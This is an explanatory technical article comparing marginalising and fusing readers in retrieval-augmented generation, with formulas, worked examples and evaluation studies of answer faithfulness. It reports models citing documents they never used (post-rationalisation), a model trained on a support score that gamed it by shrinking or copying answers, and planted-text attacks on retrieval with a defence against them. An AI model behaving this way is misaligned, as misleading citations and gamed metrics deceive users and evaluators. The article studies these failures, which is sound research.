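# Marginalising over retrieved documents or fusing them in one decoder: which gives more faithful answers to multi-document questions

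## The two methods and what counts as a faithful answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a program looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The name dates from 2020, and AI search engines and assistants now routinely use the method. The two main parts of a RAG system are the retriever and the reader. The retriever scores the documents in a collection against the question and passes the k best, often about five, to the reader. The reader is the language model that writes the answer from the question and those documents.

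Many questions can be answered from one document, but some need several. Someone who asks which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or Tower Bridge, needs one page that dates the tower to 1889 and another that dates the bridge to 1894, because no single page may compare the two. Test collections contain many such questions, including one that asks what type of place Regency Road in Adelaide and Klemzig in South Australia have in common. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split this question into one sub-question per place and scored ten retrieved passages against each. The best passage for Regency Road scored 0.47 on the Regency Road sub-question and 0.03 on the Klemzig one. The best passage for Klemzig scored 0.30 on the Klemzig sub-question and 0.01 on the Regency Road one.

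The reader can process the retrieved documents one at a time, with the system averaging the resulting predictions, or all together. This choice affects how much the answer is based on the documents, which is the main purpose of retrieving them.

### How a reader produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, given the question, the documents and the answer so far. It converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

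The readers of 2020 to 2022, such as BART and T5, had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder writes the answer. At each step, it uses attention to compute a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, which lets a date in a document affect the next word of the answer. Most current language models have only a decoder, whose attention covers the prompt and the text the model has already written.

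*FACTUM* (2026), a method for detecting false citations, describes attention as the pathway from the retrieved documents to the answer. The other source of content is parametric memory, the information stored in the reader's weights. A large model very likely has 1889 and 1894 stored there already, and the finished sentence doesn't show whether the dates came from the documents or the weights.

### Marginalising and fusing

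A system that marginalises has the reader answer the question from each document separately. It weights each prediction by a probability for the document, which usually comes from the retriever's scores, and adds the results. It can do this over whole answers (RAG-Sequence) or separately at every token (RAG-Token). An answer that several documents support gets weight from each of them. Reading the documents separately is a problem for the Eiffel Tower question, because the tower's page gives only one of the two dates, and the reader has to get the other from memory or guess.

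In a system that fuses, one decoder attends to all the documents while it writes a single answer, so both dates are available when it compares them. In Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a design for encoder–decoder models, the encoder processes each document separately and only the decoder draws on all of them. The common form today is the concatenated prompt. The system joins the question and the documents, in descending order of relevance, into one sequence, and the model continues it token by token, as in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). Fusing makes an answer harder to trace to particular documents, because it yields one probability that depends on all of them jointly, whereas marginalising keeps a separate term in the sum for each document.

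### Four properties that share one name

"Faithful" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) defines a citation as faithful only if the model's internal computation used the cited document to construct the answer. A system could do very well by the first definition and badly by the second.

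Four properties of an answer are worth distinguishing. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer supplied with the question. It is supported if the documents state what it asserts. It relies on the documents if changing the relevant passage changes the answer. It reports disagreement fairly if it mentions any contradictions between the documents.

An answer is faithful in the full sense when the documents support it and the model relied on them to produce it. For citations, Albarede and colleagues express this as three increasingly strict conditions, none of which requires the statement to be true: the cited document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and the model causally relied on it when generating the statement.

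*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of an answer that is correct but unfaithful. A model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document states that it is Berlin. If the model writes "Berlin" from memory, then finds this document and cites it, the answer and citation are both correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The text would be the same if the model had used the document. The harm is slight in this case but greater in van Dort and Heuss's example of a question about drug interactions, where the user often cannot judge the source and takes the citation as a sign that the system consulted it.

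Conversely, an answer can be faithful but false. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 examples by replacing names in documents with other names of the same type. One passage said that the Virgin Mary appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous at Lourdes in 1858, and the edited version replaces Bernadette with Kiyomori. A reader that answers "Kiyomori" is faithful to the edited document even though it gets the original story wrong.

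Suppose two documents disagree, with one giving a library's closing time as five o'clock and the other as seven. The answer "seven" has support, may well show reliance, and may even be correct, but it leaves the user unaware that the documents conflict.

### What each measure can and cannot detect

Exact match, the traditional measure of correctness, counts an answer as right only if its text is identical to the reference, usually after minor tidying. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. Both tend to underrate current models, which often give longer answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. Exact match correlated with these verdicts at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best of three language-model judges reached 0.85. An answer of "93.5%" fails against a reference of "93.5".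 However, *CUS-QA* (2025) found that on questions whose answers are mostly names, string-based metrics rank whole systems much as people do.

Language-model judges have improved on this, but their raw agreement with people can overstate their reliability. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge's scores for list answers correlated with human scores at 0.965. It agreed with people on 92.8% of individual list items, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.793. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much larger correction on one benchmark with three possible verdicts, where raw agreement of 80–85% amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48.

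The larger problem is that a correctness score doesn't measure whether an answer is based on the documents. Elchafei and colleagues asked three models for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier; the reference answer was "Serb". GPT-4o mini got it right only when it had no documents. When it had documents and could also use its own knowledge, it answered "Bosnian", and when told to use only the documents, it declined to answer. The correct answer gets full marks on F1, even though it can't be faithful to documents the model didn't have.

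Word overlap with the source is an easily computed proxy for support. Pham and colleagues define a copy share, the fraction of an answer's words that fall inside verbatim matches of some minimum length with the passages. High overlap does tend to go with support. In one set of human-labelled answers, people marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences that the models worded themselves. But a copied sentence can be irrelevant to the question, and overlap can be low even when the answer is a sound inference, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened first", which may appear in neither page.

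Entailment checks try to measure support directly. A second model takes the passage as premise and the answer as hypothesis, and estimates whether the answer follows from the passage. Elchafei and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Van Dort and Heuss point out that such checks establish that a source could support a claim, but not whether it caused the claim.

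They are also easy to satisfy with poor answers. Copied sentences pass almost automatically, and so do uninformative ones, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on such a score, its share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, its copy share nearly doubled, and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty on copying led the model to decline 64.5% of the questions. A high support score therefore means little without the answer length and refusal rate.

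When a question needs several documents, the faithfulness score depends heavily on whether the check compares the answer with one passage or all of them. No single page entails that the tower opened before the bridge, so a check that compares each sentence with only one passage will mark that claim down even when it correctly combines two. This puts fusing at a particular disadvantage, because its purpose is to combine documents.

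The best-known form of human rating has the same problem. In the RAG track at TREC, an evaluation campaign run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raters grade each sentence as having full, partial or no support. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), raters in 2025 judged only the first document each sentence cited, as they had the year before. A sentence that relies on two documents may therefore be graded as having partial support at most.

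People do not agree reliably either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human raters with GPT-4o on 45 systems. The labels matched in 56% of cases when the raters worked from scratch and in 72% when they first saw the model's label, though part of that rise could come from raters deferring to the model. Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements afresh, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original rater about a third of the time. Some raters had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked sentences as fully supported when the passage did not back them, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that these raters relied on their own knowledge of the topic instead of the passage.

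All of these measures assess only the finished text, so none can show whether the model relied on the documents. To test that, researchers edit the documents and observe what changes. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which *Jevidence* (2026) defines as deleting each piece of a document in turn and recomputing the probabilities of the possible answers. It takes one run per piece plus one for the original, and it fails when a fact appears more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long illustrated documents in which a figure in a chart often recurs in the text. Where such copies existed, 41% to 56% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct when the marked passage was masked but became wrong when every copy was masked. Retrieved documents are prone to such repetition because the retriever selects them for similarity to the same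 question. In one of the two collections that Yuan and colleagues examined, 52% of questions had a fact that more than one retrieved candidate could supply. Even masking every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used.

A second kind of edit replaces the answer in the document, as in the Lourdes example. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 71% to 59% when irrelevant passages accompanied the right one, and to 56% when swapped names made the document contradict the model's memory. Such tests are often summarised by the memorisation ratio, which is the share of old answers among outputs that give either the old answer or the new one, so it excludes outputs that give neither. The edited text can also be absurd, as in a passage from the collection by Ju and colleagues that places the city of Amritsar in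 Illinois, and it is arguably reasonable for a model to reject such a claim.

The third kind of edit plants text to test citations. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for RAG, and appended them to other documents. The model then cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was a random document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the rate at which it cited the same document with nothing planted. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

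This happened for 9–15% of cited claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on web text. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the lower numbers are not evidence of progress. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, which suggests that improving correctness does not by itself make a model rely on the passages it cites. They concede that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

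*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) cites repeated warnings that attention weights are an unreliable guide to which evidence a model used. Van Dort and Heuss instead swapped internal signals between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Whether the model cited a document seemed to depend heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and the model's representation of its own answer was not among the decisive factors. They tested only one 8-billion-parameter model on short factual questions, but their finding is consistent with the planted-phrase results.

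Fair reporting of disagreement is the hardest of the four properties to score with these tools. If one page lists the library's closing time as five and another lists it as seven, exact match against a single reference penalises an answer that gives both. An entailment check that needs only one supporting passage gives full marks to "seven" alone. Removing the page that lists seven would show that the answer relied on it, but not that the answer omitted the time on the other page.

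## The case for marginalising over documents

Marginalising began as a way to train a question-answering system without telling it where the answers were. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) introduced ORQA, which was trained only on questions and their answers. It had to search Wikipedia for evidence, and its designers treated the right passage as an unknown. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, extended the approach to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from ordinary text. Both systems could only copy answers out of passages. Later that year, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, applied the approach to BART, which can write any text, and named the result RAG. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, called it "in some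 sense the encoder-decoder version of the REALM model".

### The document as an unknown

Training data for question answering usually contain a question, x, and an answer, y, but not the document, z, that a reader would need. Statisticians' term for an unobserved quantity of this kind is a latent variable, and the standard treatment is to consider every value it could take. For each document in the collection, the system multiplies the probability that this is the right document by the probability of the answer given that document. It then adds up the products:

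$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The retriever supplies the document prior, p(z | x). RAG's retriever, Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), uses two copies of BERT, a small language model that produces vectors. One copy turns the question into a vector, and the other turns each document into a vector. A document's score is the inner product of its vector and the question's, and the retriever converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax.

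Lewis and colleagues used a collection of 21 million 100-word passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia. Summing over all of them would take 21 million runs of the reader for every question. The top-k approximation keeps only the k documents with the highest priors, which Guu and colleagues consider reasonable if most documents have a prior near zero. The system rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, so five useless documents carry as much total weight as five good ones. REALM partly remedied this by always including an empty "null document" in its list, which could take the weight when no retrieved text helped. Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of this, found that none improved performance, and left it out.

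### Summing over answers or over tokens

RAG-Sequence assumes that one document is responsible for the whole answer. The reader scores the complete answer under each document, and the sum comes last:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, y_i is the token at position i, and y_{1:i−1} is the sequence of tokens before it. The Greek letters show which component supplies each probability, with η for the retriever's parameters and θ for the reader's. Π is a product over the answer's tokens.

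RAG-Token allows a different document to be responsible for each token, so it sums over documents at every position and multiplies afterwards:

$$p_{\text{Tok}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

For an answer of one token, the formulas give the same result.

### Training and decoding

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the reference answer's probability, added up over all question–answer pairs j in the training data:

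$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j}-\log p(y_j\mid x_j)$$

Training updates BART and the retriever's question encoder. Lewis and colleagues left the document encoder fixed because changing it would mean recomputing the vectors of all 21 million passages. They retrieved five or ten documents per question during training and saw no significant difference between the two. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer, so it falls whether BART draws that answer from a document or from memory.

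To look for the most probable answer, RAG-Token can use ordinary beam search, which extends several partial answers token by token and keeps the best few at each step. RAG-Sequence needs more work because it combines the documents' scores only once an answer is complete. In thorough decoding, the reader runs a separate beam search for each document, and the system pools the candidate answers. If a candidate is missing from a document's search, the reader makes an extra pass to score it with that document. For each candidate, the system then multiplies each document's score by that document's prior and adds the results. Fast decoding skips the extra passes and treats the missing scores as zero.

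For short factual answers, Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding with 50 documents and one candidate from each. In the worst case, where all 50 candidates differ, this requires 2,450 extra scorings per question. For longer outputs, they used fast decoding with ten documents because thorough decoding brought no improvement. Under either procedure, the reader generated each RAG-Sequence candidate from exactly one document, whereas a RAG-Token answer may not match what the reader would have generated from any single document.

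### How the weights change as the answer grows

The formulas appear to differ only in the order of a sum and a product, but the order has a large effect on the document weights. To see it, write RAG-Sequence one token at a time. The probability of the next token is the probability of the answer including that token, divided by the probability of the answer without it. For RAG-Sequence this gives

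$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

where

$$p(z\mid x,y_{1:i-1})=\frac{p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_{1:i-1}\mid x,z)}{\sum_{z'}p_\eta(z'\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_{1:i-1}\mid x,z')}$$

The fraction is the document posterior, given by Bayes' rule. It starts at the prior, then rises for documents that made the words so far likely and falls for the others. RAG-Token has the same outer sum, but it uses the original prior, p_η(z | x), at every position, however unlikely a document made the words so far.

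Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower and Tower Bridge opened, and the retriever gives each landmark's page a weight of 0.5. Treat the answer as two tokens, "1889" and "1894". With the tower's page, the reader gives "1889" a probability of 0.9 and "1894" a probability of 0.1. With the bridge's page, the figures are reversed. RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token both give "1889" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. RAG-Sequence then moves 90% of the weight to the tower's page, which doesn't contain the bridge's date. This gives "1894" a probability of 0.18 and the whole answer 0.09. RAG-Token leaves the weights at 0.5, so "1894" has a probability of 0.5 and the whole answer 0.25.

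Now suppose that one page gives both dates, so that the reader assigns each token 0.9 given that page and 0.1 given the other. RAG-Sequence scores the answer at 0.41, while RAG-Token scores it at 0.25 again. RAG-Sequence therefore gives a much higher score to an answer when a single document supports all of it, while RAG-Token gives the same score to an answer pieced together from two documents. This helps RAG-Token answer questions that need two pages, but it also lets RAG-Token combine a first name from one document with a surname from another.

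The same gap appears when averaging over versions of a model instead of documents. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes that token-level and sequence-level averaging generally give the same text different probabilities in that setting. Later methods have moved away from RAG-Token's fixed document weights. *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) proposes new weights at each step, which favour documents that make the model more certain of the next token.

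*BERAG* (2026), a method for answering questions about images, applies the Bayesian update explicitly after each word. The identity above gives per-token terms for RAG-Sequence's probability, provided that the system keeps a running weight for every document. Lewis and colleagues had written that this probability does not break down into conventional per-token terms, so a single beam search couldn't handle it. *BERAG* differs from RAG-Sequence mainly in taking its prior from a small trained layer on top of the language model instead of from the retriever's scores.

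### Why marginalising might make answers more faithful

Each term in the sum belongs to one named document, so a marginalising system can report how much of an answer's probability came from each document. In an example from Guu and colleagues, the model had to fill in the missing word "Fermat" in a sentence about 3 being a Fermat prime. Without retrieval, BERT gave "Fermat" a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. With a passage about 257 being a Fermat prime, the probability was 1.0, and the weighted sum over eight documents was 0.129. That passage's weight was therefore at most 0.129, and the other seven documents supplied any remainder of the sum. Guu and colleagues argue that users need to know where an answer came from to trust it, although they were comparing their system with ones that store knowledge as unlabelled vectors, not with ones that fuse documents.

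The separate terms also allow one test of how much an answer relies on a document with almost no extra computation. The system drops that document's term and rescales the other weights to find how the answer's probability would change without it. A fused reader has to run again for each document it leaves out.

Marginalising also prevents a misleading sentence in one document from changing how the model interprets another, because the model processes each document separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses this property to defend against planted text. Its method has the model predict the next token from isolated groups of passages and adds up the predictions. Because no probability can exceed one, a malicious passage has only limited influence on the total. In RAG, a document with a weight of 0.2 can contribute at most 0.2 to the probability of an answer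 under RAG-Sequence, or of the next token under RAG-Token.

That limit depends on the weights. If the retriever gives a planted passage a weight of 0.9, reading it separately offers little protection. The separation is also incomplete in RAG-Token, because the reader predicts each token from one document and the answer so far. Once a word from a bad document enters the answer, it affects later predictions from all the good ones. RAG-Sequence avoids this because the reader generates each candidate from a single document, and other documents can change only its score.

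The weights are also easy to inspect. According to Hugging Face's *RAG*, the documentation for a widely used version of the code, the model outputs a score for each retrieved document and can return the documents' identifiers on request. A fused reader produces no comparable number, although interpreting these scores is harder than obtaining them.

Finally, the retriever can learn from answers alone. When the reader predicts the right answer better from one document than from the weighted average, training raises that document's score. On the development set of Natural Questions, which pairs real Google queries with short answers, Lewis and colleagues found that this training raised exact match from 41.2 to 44.0 for RAG-Sequence and from 37.8 to 43.5 for RAG-Token. They also trained RAG to judge whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, without showing it which articles held the evidence.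 In 71% of cases, the top retrieved document came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90%, at least one of the top ten did.

Glass, Rossiello and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling*, directly measured how training on answers alone affects retrieval. In slot filling, the system receives an entity and a relation, such as a book and "author", and supplies the missing value. They scored retrieval by R-Precision, which is the share of the top R results that are correct when a query has R correct passages. Training on answers alone raised R-Precision from 19.5% to 53.0% on the T-REx dataset and from 45.5% to 68.1% on zsRE. Training on labelled evidence instead gave 49.0% on T-REx and 94.6% on zsRE, so training on answers alone was slightly better on T-REx and much worse on zsRE.

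However, both groups relied indirectly on labelled evidence, because they started from a DPR retriever that had already learned from passages known to contain answers. Their results show that marginalising can adapt a competent retriever to a new task. REALM is better evidence that labels are unnecessary from the start, since Guu and colleagues first trained its retriever to match sentences with the documents they came from, which requires no human labels.

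### What the original experiments found

On the Natural Questions test set, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 and RAG-Token 44.1 by exact match. Lewis and colleagues compared these with 41.5 for DPR with a reader that copies out answers, 40.4 for REALM, and 34.5 for a T5 model with 11 billion parameters and no documents. RAG had about 626 million trainable parameters, so retrieval more than made up for its smaller size relative to T5. The gap between the two forms of RAG is about 14 of roughly 3,600 questions, and RAG-Sequence had 50 documents to RAG-Token's 15, so the gap is weak evidence about which is better.

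RAG-Sequence kept improving on Natural Questions as the number of documents grew, while RAG-Token peaked at ten. A plausible explanation, which Lewis and colleagues didn't test, is that RAG-Sequence's posterior over documents can discount an irrelevant one after a word or two, whereas in RAG-Token every extra document keeps its share of the weight until the end of the answer.

The human ratings compared clues written in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants identify an entity from a fact about it. Evaluators saw the entity and two clues, one from RAG-Token and one from a BART model trained on the same task without retrieval. They didn't know which model wrote which clue and could look things up online. Across 452 pairs, they judged RAG-Token more factual in 42.7% and BART more factual in 7.1%. They judged both clues good in 11.7% and both poor in 17.7%, and reached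 no majority in the rest. For "Washington", BART wrote incorrectly that the state has the most counties in the US, while RAG-Token wrote that it is the only state named after a president.

This is a large difference, but the instructions defined a factual clue as one that trusted outside sources could corroborate. The ratings therefore measure correctness, not whether the retrieved documents supported the clues. They also cover only RAG-Token. It had better automatic scores than RAG-Sequence on this task, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to clues often combining two pieces of information.

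The index-swap experiment by Lewis and colleagues comes closest to measuring faithfulness. They listed 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked one trained model "Who is…?" for each office, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then with one from 2018. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With mismatched years, it correctly named 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

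Since the model's weights stayed the same, the change in its answers must have come from the documents. This dependence on the documents is reliance, the third of the four properties of an answer. Both indexes contained real, plausible text, so the design avoids a weakness of tests that replace names artificially. The mismatched scores are harder to interpret. A 2018 page often mentions a former leader, so some of the 12% may reflect a misreading of the documents instead of memory. Even a page from late 2016 can name someone who has won an election but not yet taken office.

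Guu and colleagues had tried something similar with REALM, replacing its 2018 index with one from 2020. With the newer index, the model could name Jennifer Lawrence as the founder of a production company whose Wikipedia page dated from 2019. But it completed a sentence about the prime minister of the United Kingdom with "Thatcher" under both indexes, perhaps because her name appears so often on Wikipedia.

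The swap shows that a marginalising system can rely on its documents, but it doesn't show that marginalising is the reason. *Atlas* (2022) describes a system that passed much the same test with a Fusion-in-Decoder reader. The questions concerned facts that changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for. The model trained on 248 questions with 2017 answers and then answered 806 test questions using each index in turn.

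| System | Old index, old answers | New index, new answers | New index, old answers | Old index, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, marginalising (Lewis and colleagues) | 70% | 68% | 12% | 4% |
| Atlas, fusing (*Atlas*) | 57.7% | 53.1% | 10.2% | 1.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two methods because the questions and model sizes differ, but the pattern is the same in both.

The comparison with BART has a similar limitation. BART received no documents, so its losses to RAG show that retrieval helps, but not whether marginalising works better than fusing. One NeurIPS reviewer suggested GPT-2 or T5 as a more interesting baseline, but that comparison would have had the same limitation unless those models had also received the documents. A test of marginalising against fusing has to use the same documents and the same underlying model for both, and vary only how the model combines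 the documents.

Glass and colleagues compared their marginalising system with Multi-DPR, which fuses the top three passages by joining them into a single input for BART. Their system got 72.6% of zsRE test answers right, against 58.0% for Multi-DPR. They take this as evidence that weighting passages and marginalising help. However, their retriever was also much better, with an R-Precision of 98.5% against 80.9%, and that alone could account for the lead.

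### Correct answers that no document contains

One of RAG's results counts against the claim that there is a document behind every prediction. On Natural Questions, RAG still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage over readers that copy answers from the documents, which would score zero in these cases. It is an advantage for accuracy, but whether it is one for faithfulness depends on where the answers came from, and they didn't break the figure down by source.

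Some of these answers may still have come from the documents. Lewis and colleagues point out that a passage can hold clues to an answer without containing it word for word. An answer inferred from such clues could be entirely faithful. Others may have come from memory, including memory of the training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and found that 32.5% were paraphrases of training questions with the same answer. For instance, the test set has a question about who plays Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and the training set has one about who "does" it.

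RAG scored 70.7 on such repeats but 24.8 on questions whose answers never occurred in training. A BART model without documents scored 67.6 and 0.8 respectively. If repeats were as common among the questions for which retrieval failed, and RAG could answer them from memorised training data as well as BART did, it would get about 22% of those questions right, nearly twice the 11.8% in question. This is a rough upper estimate, because DPR was trained on the same questions and probably failed less often on repeats, but it shows that memorised answers could account for the whole 11.8%.

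Marginalising does not filter out these answers. Suppose none of five documents mentions the answer, but the reader gives it a probability of 0.6 from memory whichever document it has. The weighted average is also 0.6. Averaging dilutes an error that comes from one document, but the reader's memory affects every term in the sum. Because the answer is equally probable given each document, the posterior over the documents is the same as the prior, and the document that the retriever ranked first still has the largest weight. A user who took that document for the source would make the same mistake as with the "Berlin" citation in the example from Wallat and colleagues.

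The null document could have revealed this. Guu and colleagues define a document's retrieval utility as the log-probability of the answer with that document minus its log-probability with the null document. In the example above, all five documents would have zero utility if the reader also gave the answer a probability of 0.6 with the null document. Measuring this takes little extra computation in a system that already reads documents one at a time. Lewis and colleagues dropped the null document because it didn't improve performance, but this also removed a way to check whether the documents affected the answer.

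Training by marginalising doesn't guarantee that the model will use the documents, either. In early experiments on story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever sometimes "collapsed" and returned the same documents for every input. BART then learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. On T-REx, Glass and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, and a RAG model still got 38.8% of answers right, compared with 88.7% when it had the correct passages. Some relations are easy to guess. For example, a French-looking name is often enough to predict that a person speaks French. Their best system, trained with a much better retriever, scored higher with the correct passages (90.2%) and lower with random ones (36.6%). The differences are small, but they suggest that a reader relies more on documents when it was trained with more useful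 ones.

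## The case for fusing documents in one decoder

A marginalising reader processes one document at a time, so it cannot compare documents. Soon after RAG appeared, Izacard and Grave (2020) removed this restriction with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*.

### How Fusion-in-Decoder works

FiD starts from T5 and, in the main experiments, takes its passages from the DPR retriever, which it leaves unchanged. Each input to the encoder contains the question, the article's title and one passage, with a short label before each part. The encoder processes each input separately. With 100 passages, it encodes the question 100 times, each time with a different passage, so the vectors for each passage already reflect the question.

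The system then places the vectors from all the passages end to end and hands them to the decoder. If H_j stands for the vectors from passage j, the probability of an answer is

$$p_{\text{FiD}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid H_1,\dots,H_k,\,y_{1:i-1}),\qquad H_j=\text{Encoder}(x,z_j)$$

This formula has no sum over documents and no document prior. FiD uses the retriever's scores only to choose which passages the reader gets. Before each token of the answer, the decoder computes attention over the vectors from every passage, so it can use the date 1889 from one page and 1894 from another in a single step. Training raises the probability of the reference answer, as in RAG.

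### What separate encoding saves

Because no token attends to a token in another passage, each extra passage adds the same amount of encoding work. Joining the passages into one input would let every token attend to every other. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, this would raise the number of token pairs in each layer from 6.25 million to 625 million. The total cost rises less steeply, because much of the encoder's work on a token is the same however long the input is. According to de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *FiDO*, the number of multiplications in one encoder layer is about

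$$12\,n_s d^2+2\,n_s n_p d$$

where n_s is the number of tokens in all the passages together, n_p is the number in one passage, and d is the length of each vector. Joining the passages replaces n_p with n_s. For the smaller of the two T5 models that Izacard and Grave used, d is 768, and the joined input would cost about six times as much.

Marginalising also encodes each document separately, so it has the same advantage over a joined input. Fusing saves work in the decoder, which writes one answer instead of one per document. That single run can still be slow. With 40 passages, de Jong and colleagues found that FiD spent most of its answering time in the decoder, because the hardware has to fetch the stored vectors of every passage for each new token. They made FiD seven times faster by letting only one decoder layer in six attend to the passages and by storing less for each token. They then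 gave it a much larger decoder, which raised exact match on the Natural Questions development set from 46.3 to 48.2. They argue that the decoder has the harder task, since it must combine information from many passages. But a larger decoder also stores more facts in its weights, so the gain may not come from combining passages better.

The order of the passages hardly matters in FiD. The encoder processes a passage the same way wherever it appears in the list, and attention computes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For this reason, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) did not shuffle or sort the passages in their experiments for *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*.

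In a concatenated prompt, the passages do attend to one another. A decoder-only model lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors for the bridge's page can reflect the tower's page only if the tower's page comes first. The model can therefore connect the passages before it starts on the answer, but the result depends on their order and, in long prompts, also on their position. FiD does not connect passages this early. In *M3*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2022) restored some of this connection by letting the question's vectors from different passages attend to one another in the encoder. They also trained the model to both copy answers from passages and write them. It scored about two points higher in exact match than earlier readers that write answers, and they found that both changes helped.

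### Why an average has a ceiling

The main theoretical argument for fusing concerns questions that need two documents. In RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer is a weighted average of its probabilities under the individual documents. Since the weights add up to one, the average can't exceed the largest of those probabilities:

$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y\mid x)\;\le\;\max_{z}\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

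A better retriever can bring the average closer to this ceiling but not above it. If one document contains the whole answer, the ceiling is high enough not to matter.

Suppose instead that someone asks how many years after the Eiffel Tower Tower Bridge opened. The answer is five, but one page gives only 1889 and the other only 1894. Suppose also that the reader has neither date in memory. With one page, it has to guess the missing date, and its guesses favour round numbers. The probabilities might look like this:

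| Answer | Tower's page alone | Bridge's page alone | RAG-Sequence, equal weights | Fused reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Ten | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

RAG-Sequence answers "ten". Moving all the weight to the tower's page would raise "five" to 0.10, still below a competing answer's 0.20. The fused reader has both dates and only needs to subtract. The 0.90 figure assumes it can subtract, which the design allows but doesn't guarantee.

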